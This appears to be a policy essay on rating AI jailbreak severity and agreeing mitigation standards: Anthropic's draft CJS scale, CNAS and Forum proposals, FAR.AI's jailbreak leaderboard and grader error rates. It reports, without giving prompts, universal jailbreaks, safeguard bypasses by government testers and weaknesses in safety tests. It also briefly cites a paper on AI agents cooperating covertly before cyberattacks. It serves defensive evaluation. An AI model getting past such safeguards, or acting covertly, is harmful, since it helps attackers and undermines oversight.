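Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocks Amazon's method in more than 99% of cases. According to Anthropic, testers from CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards, agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. But the new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. If the jailbreak gave attackers nothing, the classifier interrupts programmers more often while making almost nobody safer. An agreed severity scale could have helped Anthropic argue that the added protection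 wasn't worth the interruptions.

The dispute also affected other companies. The White House asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6, which OpenAI then released in stages, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). Sacks, who had defended the order against Anthropic two weeks earlier, now warned that restricting access to the best American models could undermine the president's strategy for winning the AI race. An administration official had told Axios that any model as capable as Mythos would need to go through the government. That threshold applies to whole models and doesn't establish which jailbreaks should lead to a shutdown.

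### How the draft scale works

Anthropic outlined the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale on 30 June. The full draft was out by 3 July, when Mitchell (2026) reported on it in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*. The partners include Amazon, whose report had started the dispute. They aim to let developers and governments discuss a jailbreak's risk in consistent terms.

Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes.

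| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Widely available tools can do the same | Expert-level answers, or much faster work for experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | A single vulnerability | Many different targets and tasks |
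| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort it takes to turn the method into a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt, or success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the method | Months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it confidential | The method is already public |

Capability gain has a top score of 4. It concerns skill in hacking, while ease of weaponisation concerns skill in using language models. A jailbreak that helps even expert hackers but takes weeks of careful prompting would score high for capability gain and low for ease of weaponisation. Capability gain is lower if the model gives many answers and only an expert could tell which ones work, because the attacker still needs that expertise.

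The assessors then work out the level in four steps.

1. They score capability gain. If it is 0, they stop and give the jailbreak the lowest level, CJS-0.
2. Otherwise, they score the other three axes.
3. They add the four scores and use a conversion table to turn the total into a provisional level.
4. They may raise this level if they think the rubric underestimates the real risk, but they may not lower it.

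The severity scale runs from CJS-0 (Informational) through CJS-1 (Low), CJS-2 (Medium) and CJS-3 (High) to CJS-4 (Critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

The draft gives three example reasons to raise a jailbreak's severity level. The jailbreak may have produced one extremely dangerous answer, such as a critical and previously unknown vulnerability in widely used software. It may exploit something so basic to the model that a repair will take a long time. Or it may be much more dangerous when combined with other unrepaired flaws. The lack of a near-term fix therefore makes a jailbreak more serious on this scale, whereas under Transluce's disclosure policy it can prevent a flaw from counting as a security vulnerability.

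Anthropic has committed to a specific response only for the most severe jailbreaks. Once it confirms that a jailbreak is this severe, for example because attackers are using it to devastate power grids or banks, it will immediately start deploying preliminary mitigations. It is also setting up a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. Anthropic and its partners plan to cover how developers should respond to jailbreaks, but the draft doesn't yet give a timeframe for fixing a Medium one.

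### Log4Shell and the three sample flaws

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a critical vulnerability in widely used logging software. The vulnerability became public in December 2021. In the example, someone jailbreaks a model and uses it to find Log4Shell. Two versions of the example are set in December 2021 and assume that no other tool or model could have found the bug. In both, the jailbreak gives the attacker something new, so it rates above CJS-0.

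In the third version, set today, the model finds the same bug, but every scanner can detect it and anyone can read about it, so the capability gain is 0 and the jailbreak is CJS-0. The model behaves the same way in each version, and only the tools available to the attacker have changed.

Flaw B, the jailbreak that reveals what an ordinary scanner would find, is much like this third version. Its capability gain is 0, so scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. The assessor never considers how many other requests it might work on or whether it is already public. But the rating covers only the demonstrated ability, so assessors would have to score the jailbreak again if the same method later uncovered vulnerabilities that no other tool could find.

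Flaws A and C are outside the scale. Flaw A, the bug in model-serving software, lets an outsider run commands without bypassing the model's safeguards, and CVSS already covers it. Flaw C, the biased hiring assistant, involves neither an attacker nor help with hacking. The draft also excludes jailbreaks for biological or chemical weapons, and tricks that reveal a model's system prompt.

If Anthropic's evidence is right, the jailbreak that Amazon reported would also be CJS-0, because weaker models could do everything in the report. Anthropic has therefore helped write a scale that supports its side of the June dispute with the government. This gives outsiders a reason to check Anthropic's tests, but it doesn't make the first axis wrong. Microsoft's criteria for harmful content, which predate the dispute, also consider whether the information was available elsewhere.

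### Adding up the scores

A jailbreak's level can depend heavily on whether its capability gain is 0 or 1. Suppose a jailbreak works on many tasks at the first attempt, and people have shared it widely on social media. It is CJS-0 if its capability gain is 0, but its level could be much higher if the gain is 1, because its high scores on the other three axes would then count. An official who thought that the exploit code in Amazon's report had saved an attacker a little time might have chosen 1 where Anthropic chose 0. The scale would have shown exactly where the two sides disagreed, but they would still have needed a test to settle it.

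Adding the scores can also give very different jailbreaks the same provisional level.

| Axis | Jailbreak for experts | Minor jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 4 | 1 |
| Breadth | 0 | 1 |
| Ease of weaponisation | 1 | 1 |
| Discoverability | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 5 | 5 |

The jailbreak for experts could have severe consequences, while the minor jailbreak helps a little with a few tasks. Assessors could raise the severity level of the jailbreak for experts, particularly if it had revealed a critical bug, but they could not lower the level of the minor one.

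A scale that adds small numbers can still have levels that are each several times more serious than the last, if every extra point multiplies the danger. If each point tripled it, for example, a jailbreak with a total of 5 would be 3 × 3 = 9 times as dangerous as one with a total of 3. Anthropic seems to mean something like this when it calls the scale "logarithmic in spirit".

But a point would have to multiply the danger by the same amount on every axis, so that going from 1 to 2 for discoverability increased it by the same factor as going from 1 to 2 for capability gain. Anthropic based the draft on its experience of preventing misuse and on feedback from its partners and the government, and it offers no measurements to show that points are equivalent across axes. The total also combines expert judgements into a single number, so it has the same weaknesses as other composite scores.

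The rule about zero capability gain is a sensible correction to adding up the scores. Without it, a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new could be rated at a high level because of its other scores, even though it is harmless however many people know about it.

### A moving baseline

Unlike a CVSS base score, a jailbreak's CJS level can fall as other tools improve, or rise when someone publishes the method. A level is therefore of little use without the assessment date and a list of the tools the assessors used for comparison.

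It is also unclear which tools should count as widely available. The draft mentions scanners, public hacking frameworks and "comparable publicly deployed resources". In April 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours. If assessors counted what a jailbroken GPT-5.5 could do, one company's weak safeguards would lower the severity ratings of other companies' jailbreaks, but leaving it out would mean underestimating what attackers already have.

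The moving baseline suits a developer deciding which jailbreak to fix first, because blocking an ability that attackers can get elsewhere protects few people. It is less suitable for a government, which needs to track changes in attackers' overall abilities as well as the extra danger from each jailbreak. If five companies released models that could all find a new class of vulnerability, a jailbreak that unlocked this ability in any one of them could be rated CJS-0, even though attackers as a whole would be much better equipped than a year earlier.

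Confidentiality also affects the level. A jailbreak gets 0 for discoverability if a trusted finder keeps it secret. This is reasonable as an estimate of how soon attackers will get it, but someone else may discover the same method. A developer could also lower the score by requiring finders to sign a non-disclosure agreement. It would be safer to base the score on how hard the jailbreak is to discover and record the finder's silence separately.

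### Raising a level but not lowering it

The rule against lowering a level gives some protection against companies that want to play down their own flaws. If the total points to High, a developer can't call the jailbreak Low because of some special circumstance. But the developer can still choose low scores on the individual axes, and a capability gain of 0 ends the process. Outsiders could check for this only if the developer published the reasons for each score. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the draft and want other developers to join the work and extend it to other catastrophic risks.

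If the rubric overestimates a jailbreak's severity, assessors have no way to correct it. They may have to respond urgently to a minor problem, which could mean blocking more legitimate work. I am less worried about this while developers grade themselves, because they have an incentive to give low severity grades.

Officials may have an incentive to grade jailbreaks too severely, since the public is more likely to blame the government for leaving a dangerous model online than for shutting down a harmless one. If governments adopt the scale, they will need a way to correct grades that are too high as well as those that are too low.

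The scale also leaves out where the model is used. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) points out that the same jailbreak is far more dangerous in a model that can change a company's production systems than in a customer-service chatbot. Companies that deploy the model would have to adjust for this themselves, and Resilient Cyber expects that most won't, as happened with CVSS. CISA has already stopped basing federal repair deadlines on CVSS and now uses SSVC, the decision-tree method. A deployer could use a jailbreak's CJS level as one input to such a tree and what its own copy of the model can access as another.

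### The case for a standing government process

On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published its own proposal, Ben Hayum's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026). It argues that jailbreaks will keep happening and that the government needs a predictable way to judge them. The first claim has mathematical support. According to Resilient Cyber, Apostol Vassilev of NIST proved in June 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt.

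CNAS also proposes four axes, which only partly match those of the CJS scale.

| CNAS axis | What it measures | Closest CJS axis |
|---|---|---|
| Universality | Whether the jailbreak works for one prompt, many in one field or many across several fields | Breadth, though only for cyber tasks |
| Depth | Whether it works for a single exchange, a longer conversation or an agent's extended task | None |
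| Unlocks | How dangerous the resulting content is, and whether people could get it elsewhere | Capability gain |
| Diffusion | How many people can obtain or reproduce it | Discoverability and, in part, ease of weaponisation |

Depth is a useful addition because a jailbreak that gets one forbidden answer may be much less dangerous than one that keeps an AI agent working on an attack for hours. Citing Anthropic's documentation of Fable 5, CNAS reports that Britain's AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. Someone using the CNAS axes would record this as an increase in depth. On the CJS scale, it might affect the scores for capability gain or breadth, but assessors would have to decide how.

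CNAS gives no points, levels or rule for combining the axes. Flaw B would be at the bottom of the "unlocks" axis, but an assessor could still worry about it if it worked across many fields. Leaving these out avoids false precision, but two officials could agree on all four axes and still disagree about the overall severity.

The more important difference is who would do the assessment. CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) to run a permanent process with six tasks:

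1. Receive reports of new jailbreaks.
2. Reproduce each attack and its variants.
3. Test it on models from across the industry.
4. Assess its severity.
5. Coordinate the sharing of information within the government.
6. Authorise public disclosure in a way that limits the security risk.

The second and third tasks would have addressed the main factual dispute in June. Government testers could have tried variants of Amazon's method on Fable 5 and compared the answers with those of GPT-5.5 and other models. Anthropic made such a comparison but had an obvious interest in the result. CNAS also wants the two agencies to meet model developers every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders have the advantage, which can change quickly. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that testers had found no universal jailbreak of its defences in more than 1,700 hours, but in February the AI Security Institute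 developed a stronger method of finding such jailbreaks.

The response would then depend on the severity. The developer might only need to patch a minor jailbreak. For more serious ones, it could redesign the safeguards, limit access to people with verified identities or, at the extreme, withdraw the model from the public. The government could also strengthen the systems that attackers were likely to target, which would help even if the developer couldn't repair the model. In June the administration demanded a fix or a withdrawal, and Lutnick then restricted access by nationality, which Anthropic couldn't check in real time.

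CNAS does not specify how severe a jailbreak must be to justify each response, so officials could still choose a shutdown for one that others considered minor. It also doesn't provide a way for developers to appeal, or a role for outside researchers or the customers who would lose access. The NSA is an awkward choice to control disclosure because it also gathers foreign intelligence and may sometimes want to keep a flaw secret. Still, requiring officials to test a jailbreak before acting would have been considerably better than a 90-minute deadline.

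Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided it uses a fair and transparent process set out in law. It has promised to give officials earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, and to notify them of significant jailbreaks. It will also take part in a government clearinghouse for cybersecurity vulnerabilities, established under an executive order of 2 June. These promises would give officials much of the information the CNAS process needs, but they bind only Anthropic.

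### The Frontier Model Forum takes up the idea

Resilient Cyber's other main objection to the CJS scale is that the companies writing it also make the models it grades. Software suppliers would face the same doubts if they ran their own scoring system. Resilient Cyber would prefer an existing group with wider membership, such as OWASP, the Cloud Security Alliance or the Coalition for Secure AI. It considers OWASP's AIVSS the most natural place for the scale, although Resilient Cyber's author discloses being a founding member of that project. AIVSS measures how an agent's abilities make a flaw worse, so it would need considerable changes to compare a jailbreak with other tools.

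Another industry group took up the idea instead. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, proposed a jailbreak rating system modelled on CVSS. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that the system considers capability gain, scope and how easy a jailbreak is to deploy. These criteria closely match the first three axes of the CJS draft.

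The Forum was a plausible place to seek wider agreement. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were early members, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications*. Anthropic had not named OpenAI or Meta among the partners drafting the CJS scale. If these companies adopt the Forum's system, a researcher who finds the same jailbreak in several companies' models could expect each company to grade it by the same criteria, though the grades might still differ.

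The members can also share their grades under an agreement they signed in March 2025 to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing* lists jailbreaks among the examples. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much its members use this agreement. The figures would be more informative if they also showed how often two companies gave the same jailbreak different grades.

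Moving the work to the Forum does not make it independent, because the Forum's members build the models. Outsiders also cannot easily see how their views have affected the criteria. Anthropic invited comments on the CJS draft from universities, civil society and governments, but asked for them by email, so critics cannot see one another's objections. A public record of comments and replies would let a security researcher check, for example, whether anyone had challenged the low discoverability score for confidential jailbreaks and why the drafters had kept it.

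### The White House's private framework

Companies have published their draft criteria for jailbreaks. By contrast, the White House announced a framework in August 2026 for evaluating what frontier models can do, but decided not to release it, according to *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026).

The government can reasonably keep its test questions secret, because a company could train a model to do well or badly on published questions, and some questions might reveal dangerous information. But it could still publish the kinds of ability it measures, the thresholds that matter and what happens when a model crosses one. Without that information, a company can't prepare for a decision like the one in June, and outsiders can't tell whether officials treat rival companies alike.

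*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes the opposite approach. NIST, the national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would write a common scale of AI hazards and set the safeguards required at each level. They would test the scale against real incidents and publish it within six months. It would be modelled on the US Department of Energy's categories for nuclear hazards and the biosafety levels used in laboratories.

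Such a scale would give public bodies more of the work and would cover weapons of mass destruction and loss of control as well as cyberattacks. But it would rate the danger of a whole model, so officials would still need a separate way to rate jailbreaks. Fable 5 could belong in a high hazard category because of the abilities its safeguards restrict, even if a particular jailbreak gave an attacker nothing new.

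## Agreeing on mitigation practices

Two developers can agree that a jailbreak is Critical on the draft severity scale and still have good reasons to respond differently. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can add a filter that screens the answers, but one that has published its model's weights can't filter or recall the copies other people run. Mitigations can also make a model less useful. The classifier that Anthropic added to Fable 5 blocks Amazon's jailbreak, but it also increases the number of harmless coding requests that get blocked, and a company whose customers are mostly programmers might reject that trade. To agree on a mitigation, people have to decide how much usefulness to give up for a given amount of protection.

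People agreeing on mitigation practices need to know whether a defence that works in one setting will work in another. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports tests by Britain's AI Security Institute in which getting help with biological misuse took five hours, while getting other harmful content took ten minutes. Models with published weights were 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

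Two organisations have tried to establish common ground on mitigation practices. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, describes the practices its members use. FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models, has set a minimum for all developers. Neither the description nor the minimum amounts to best practice, which would require evidence that a measure works better than the alternatives at an acceptable cost.

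### Developers describe their own practice

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) covers three dangers: help with weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyberattacks, and AI that acts or improves itself autonomously. It describes five common types of mitigation.

| Type | Aim | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Capability limitation | Keep dangerous knowledge out of the model | Filtering training data; making a model "unlearn" a subject |
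| Behavioural alignment | Train the model to refuse dangerous requests and keep to appropriate goals | Training on examples of refusals |
| Detection and intervention | Notice dangerous use and respond | Classifiers that screen requests and answers |
| Access control | Limit who can use the model and what it can reach | Identity checks; release in stages |
| Supporting ecosystem | Help others defend themselves | Sharing information; early warnings |

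The Forum presents these practices as options. It calls them "current, emerging and experimental", says some won't suit every model, and expects developers to combine several. It is firmer on some points, such as advising developers not to rely on data filtering alone.

The Forum acknowledges that removing dangerous training data has limits. Data about pathogens helps a model assist with vaccines, but could also help someone make a pathogen more dangerous. Removing all of it would severely damage the model's usefulness in medicine and science, and the model might still work out dangerous methods from harmless facts. Unlearning may be easy to reverse with a little extra training. The Forum also considers it an open question whether developers can reliably train a model to behave well. For now, developers rely more on measures they apply after release.

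A list like this gives developers a shared vocabulary, and a newcomer could use it to find gaps in its defences. But the categories are too broad to show whether a company is doing enough, since "detection and intervention" covers both an easily fooled filter and an excellent one.

Forum members also have to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. They first test whether it has crossed a threshold of dangerous ability. If it has, they add mitigations and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) reports an emerging consensus on two cyber thresholds. A model crosses the first if it significantly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and the second if it can complete an attack without human help.

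The companies' own wording varies considerably.

| Company | A threshold for cyberattacks |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Materially helps a moderately skilled person find valuable new vulnerabilities and automate attacks on them |
| Anthropic | Significantly enhances or automates sophisticated, destructive attacks |
| Google DeepMind | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
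| Meta | Breaks into a well-protected corporate network from start to finish, automatically |

Suppose a model helps a computer science student find a valuable new vulnerability and automate an attack on it, but can't break into a well-protected network alone. The model would probably cross Amazon's threshold, but not the one listed for Meta. Whether it crossed Anthropic's would depend on the meaning of "significantly". The Frontier Model Forum admits that developers still have to judge what such words mean, which makes their decisions hard to compare. It also finds "limited consensus" on best practice for protecting the networks that attackers target, so the meaning of "well-protected" is uncertain too.

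Most of these thresholds cover help for unskilled attackers but not for highly skilled ones. But the jailbreak severity scale gives a high score to a jailbreak that greatly speeds up experts' work. Companies could therefore agree that a jailbreak was severe even though the model had never crossed a threshold that required strong safeguards.

The Forum's members can also learn from each other's defences through their information-sharing agreement. A company that blocks a new attack can warn its rivals, which could help a mitigation spread quickly. But a warning doesn't oblige them to act, and competition law limits how far rivals can go in agreeing to restrict their products.

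### FAR.AI's Minimal Standard

FAR.AI published its Minimal Standard for Safeguards in July 2026, along with a ranking of four companies' models. According to FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), developers had previously described their safeguards in their own terms, usually by comparing a new model with their last one. FAR.AI wanted a common measure because an attacker can try another model when one refuses.

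Version 1.0 has three main elements:

1. It covers cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons.
2. It specifies a set of common jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, and ways of combining them.
3. It requires "reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards", so that no known or easily discovered version of these jailbreaks can reliably get usable help from the model.

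The standard specifies which attacks a model must withstand but lets the developer choose the defences. A company that finds a better method can therefore still meet the standard, which partly solves the problem of defences that don't transfer between systems. Separately from the standard, *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026) recommends that developers monitor the model's written reasoning and its internal activity, and filter requests and answers independently. It also recommends training the model to put the developer's rules above a user's instructions, and testing combinations of attacks as well as single ones.

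To test the models, FAR.AI assembled 1,000 jailbreaks at random from its collection of techniques, and an experienced tester designed another 500. Each jailbreak had to pass three stages in a given subject, such as chemical weapons:

1. FAR.AI tries it with eight dangerous requests, and continues if at least four succeed.
2. It tries 24 new requests, and continues if at least 12 succeed.
3. It tries the full set of 72. If at least 54 succeed, or 75%, the jailbreak counts as universal.

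An attempt counts as successful only if it passes three automated graders. One checks whether the answer gives usable help, another whether it addresses the request, and the third whether it contains at least half of the harmful information on a prepared list. Outside specialists reviewed half of the requests. They agreed less about chemistry and explosives than about other subjects, because some of the procedures also have legitimate uses. Still, the models refused nearly all of these requests unless someone used a jailbreak.

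The results for each company's newest model were far apart.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Among 500 designed by an expert | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

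The costs apply to an attacker who has FAR.AI's tools and chooses combinations at random, so they are better for comparing models than for estimating what a criminal would spend.

Rohin Shah, who directs safety and alignment research for advanced AI at Google DeepMind, replied that the results were not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini because some jailbreaks are more severe than others. SpaceXAI did not respond to a reporter's request for comment.

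Shah is right about the limits of the test, since Timm and colleagues did not check whether the answers were accurate or how much they would help an attacker beyond existing tools. Some of the 231 jailbreaks might therefore get a low severity rating. But each got past the safeguards on at least three-quarters of the requests in a dangerous subject, and two rival companies had blocked them all. That is good evidence of a gap in Gemini's defences, even if it is unclear how dangerous the gap is.

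Google could have learned from Anthropic and OpenAI under the Forum's agreement. Outsiders can't tell whether the two companies shared nothing useful, their defences didn't suit Gemini, or Google chose not to act.

### How much a pass proves

The graders agreed with human reviewers on 89% of a sample of 600 answers, but most of their errors made the models look more resistant to attack than they were. They missed 23.6% of successful attacks and wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes.

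The graders' misses matter because a jailbreak has to score 75% to count as universal. If they missed 23.6% of successes for every jailbreak, one that worked on all 72 requests would score about 76% and only just count, while one that worked on 95% of them would score about 73% and not count. In biology the graders missed 33%, so even a perfect jailbreak would score only 67%. The errors can't be spread quite that evenly, since FAR.AI found ten universal biological jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3. Graders presumably recognise a clear, detailed answer more easily than a borderline one. Still, the test could easily pass a model that should fail.

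The ranking is more reliable than the pass mark, because the graders missed similar shares of successes for the two weaker companies' models. For the stronger models, a result of zero is reassuring, but many jailbreaks could remain undiscovered. If 0.3% of all combinations worked, a random sample of 1,000 would contain none about one time in 20. FAR.AI's techniques allow more than 100 million combinations, so 0.3% would be over 300,000 jailbreaks.

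The standard also leaves out attacks that adapt to the model's responses. Timm and colleagues excluded them because they cost much more to run, though they can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. The test covered only conversations, not agents that use other software.

A US government test shows how a different method can give a less favorable result. *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) describes how investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, got past the safeguards of four major AI platforms and obtained plans for building an explosive or attacking the electrical grid. Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) says the tests took place in spring 2026 and that each platform took less than 12 hours. Company officials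 generally responded that they would keep improving safety.

These findings are compatible with FAR.AI's. The investigators tested earlier, when the companies may have been using different models and safeguards. Some of their scenarios were also physical attacks on the grid, which FAR.AI's standard doesn't cover. And they needed only one workable plan from each platform, whereas FAR.AI was looking for a method that worked on most requests, so a model could meet the Minimal Standard and still give a patient attacker one dangerous answer.

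Developers have released newer models since the July results. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, estimates the chance that a jailbreak succeeds in one attempt. In November 2026, its estimates for chemical weapons were 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of success after about 12 attempts on the Google model and 50 on the OpenAI one. Real attempts aren't independent, because developers can ban attackers, who also learn from their failures. These percentages can't show whether Google has closed the gap that FAR.AI found, because Gray Swan and FAR.AI measure different things.

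### The gap between ordinary and adversarial conditions

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and researchers that develops AI benchmarks, uses a third measure, the resilience gap. It tests how often a model responds safely to plainly worded dangerous requests, then repeats the test using known jailbreaks. The resilience gap is the drop in the rate of safe responses.

Suppose a model responds safely to 950 of 1,000 plain requests, but to only 750 of them once a jailbreak is added. Its safety score falls from 95% to 75%, a gap of 20 percentage points. Developers need to fix a low score on plain requests differently from a large gap, because the low score suggests that they haven't trained the model to refuse those requests, while the large gap suggests that its refusals are easy to get around.

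The gap can mislead if people quote it alone. A second model that fell from 60% to 55% would have a gap of only 5 points, but would give dangerous answers far more often than the first, with or without a jailbreak. A standard based on this measure would need a minimum score under attack as well as a maximum gap.

The latest version provides a taxonomy of jailbreaks and a method for building tests from it, but does not yet supply such scores. MLCommons states that the version is "not a Benchmark release". Each attack belongs in exactly one category, so two laboratories can show they have tested the same range of attacks. The taxonomy covers only single-prompt attacks, and MLCommons still has to implement attacks for every category and extend the method to images. MLCommons also advises testers to check their graders separately on each family of attacks, because a grader that does well on average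 can still do poorly on one family.

MLCommons wants outsiders to be able to regenerate and check each test. FAR.AI withholds details of successful jailbreaks from the public to avoid helping attackers, but shares them in full on request with governments, developers and established security researchers. Both aims are reasonable, and a shared standard would have to reconcile them. One way would be to publish the method and let several independent laboratories hold the dangerous prompts.

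### Common, minimum and best

The Forum's description was easier to agree on because no member had to change anything. FAR.AI's standard is more useful to a customer or regulator because a model can fail it. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the AI systems they buy to meet the standard. Governments would have to specify the version, since FAR.AI plans to revise the standard as attacks change.

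FAR.AI based its minimum standard on existing practice, so it can answer the objection that nobody could meet it. Anthropic's and OpenAI's older models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also withstood every attack in the test. But Timm and colleagues are too optimistic when they write that developers can meet the standard "simply by implementing" published defences, because they also attribute the strongest safeguards to more than a year of repeated testing and improvement. A company that starts now can avoid some of its rivals' mistakes, but it would still have to adapt the defences to its own model.

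A single minimum standard would be even harder to meet for developers that publish their weights. All the models in FAR.AI's test were closed, so their developers could screen requests and answers on their own servers. Anyone who downloads an open model can leave such filters out. A single standard might therefore rule out the most dangerous open models. People who would welcome this should argue for it openly instead of introducing it through a test designed for closed models.

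A minimum standard drawn from current practice also can't require more than some developer already does. If no developer can withstand attacks that adapt to its model, the standard won't require anyone to do so, however dangerous the models become. It will become stricter only if at least one company keeps investing in better safeguards. A standard based on acceptable harm could require more, and under it a company might have to delay releasing a model until someone invents a better defence. The Forum's two-stage process allows for this in principle, but each developer decides for itself how much remaining risk is acceptable.

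FAR.AI sometimes calls the defences behind its floor "best-practice", which goes further than the evidence. Its test compared whole systems, each with a different model, different training and several layers of safeguards, so it can't show which layer was responsible for the results. Davies reports that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months, and that a model's general ability was a poor predictor of its resistance. This is encouraging evidence that deliberate work on safeguards makes models harder to jailbreak, but it doesn't identify the best safeguard either.

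A developer could measure how much each safeguard contributes by testing one model with each safeguard switched off in turn. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers already assess mitigations both individually and in combination, so some may have the necessary figures. If they published them, other companies could repeat the comparison on their own models. A practice that worked in several systems, including against attackers who knew about it, would have a much stronger claim to be called a best practice than one that worked only for the developer that introduced it.

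The comparison would also have to include how often safeguards disrupt harmless use. All of FAR.AI's requests are harmful, so a model that refused to answer anything would get a perfect score. For the same reason, the ranking doesn't penalize Fable 5's new classifier for interrupting ordinary coding. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that combines five tests to measure how well models refuse harmful requests while answering harmless ones. This is a fairer basis for comparing safeguards, though people also need to see the two results separately, because a hospital and a school might reasonably balance them differently.

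People would also have to agree on what the safeguards should achieve. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) recommends that developers begin any evaluation by stating the requirements their safeguards must meet. According to GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, there is still no agreed way to judge whether safeguards against biological misuse are effective or how much stronger they should become as models improve.

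Written commitments can help companies agree on mitigation practices, but they are weak evidence of protection. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) assesses the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria. This comparison covers what companies have promised, so a company could score well and still run a model that anyone can jailbreak for $58.

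### A repair for flaw C

None of these documents covers how an employer could repair flaw C, the biased hiring assistant. The Forum's reports cover threats to national security and public safety, and FAR.AI's standard covers weapons and cyberattacks. Better filters would not help, because there is no forbidden request or answer to block.

The employer and the vendor could consider several repairs, each with its own cost:

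- Hiding names from the assistant is cheap, but an address, a school or a language may still reveal an applicant's ethnic group.
- Retraining the model might remove the bias, but only the vendor can usually do it, and the new version could treat another group worse.
- Adjusting the scores of the affected group would narrow the gap directly, but could be illegal in some countries.
- Using the assistant only to summarise applications would leave the ranking to a recruiter, who would need more time and might also be biased.

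Whichever they chose, they would need to test it. Suppose an auditor submits 1,000 pairs of applications that are identical except for the name, and the favoured group's name ranks higher in 600 of them. Without bias, the number would normally fall between about 470 and 530, so the assistant is clearly biased. After the repair, the number drops to 515, which is consistent with no bias but also with a true rate of up to about 54.6%. A rate that high could affect many people if the employer receives thousands of applications. A minimum standard for hiring tools would therefore have to specify both the number of pairs and the largest acceptable gap. The auditor would also have to test other groups, check that the assistant still identified qualified applicants, and repeat the work whenever the vendor changed the model.

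A successful repair would protect future applicants but do nothing for those the assistant had already ranked too low. A developer that blocks a jailbreak can usually concentrate on preventing further misuse, but an employer with flaw C would also have to reassess the past applicants affected. If it had already filled the job, it might owe them compensation or an interview for the next vacancy, and applicants would need a say in which was adequate.

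## Rules for reaching agreement in a mixed body

If employers, software vendors and job applicants all have a say in repairing a biased hiring assistant, they need a way to settle disagreements. Standards bodies have long had rules for this. *Revised Circular A-119*, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) policy on federal use of technical standards, last revised in 2016, lists five attributes of a voluntary consensus standard. Under the circular, a standard can define terms, classify things or specify test methods, so a shared definition of "AI vulnerability" could qualify, but a company's code of ethics could not.

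### The five attributes

| Attribute | What it requires | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | Interested parties can take part on equal terms, under published procedures | A few organisations settling the criteria in private |
| Balance | Many kinds of participant, with no single interest in control | One industry outvoting everyone else |
| Due process | Notice of meetings, time to study drafts, access to others' objections and an impartial way to resolve conflicts | A chair rushing a draft through or ignoring objections |
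| Appeals | An impartial hearing for complaints about procedure | Leaders breaking the rules without consequence |
| Consensus | General agreement, after fair consideration of objections | A bare majority overriding a whole group, or one member blocking everything |

ISO, the international standards organisation, defines consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. Participants must also try to take everyone's views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments, but they don't have to be unanimous. Who objects matters as well as how many, so firm opposition from one whole group may be a bigger obstacle than ten scattered complaints.

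Wider participation takes time, and OMB weakened some of its proposals for that reason. Its draft would have given people a chance to participate "at all stages" and "full access" to each other's objections. After commenters complained about the burden, OMB removed the first phrase and limited access to what participants need to resolve objections and appeals. But it strengthened the balance requirement by adding that no single interest should dominate decisions.

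### MOSAIC

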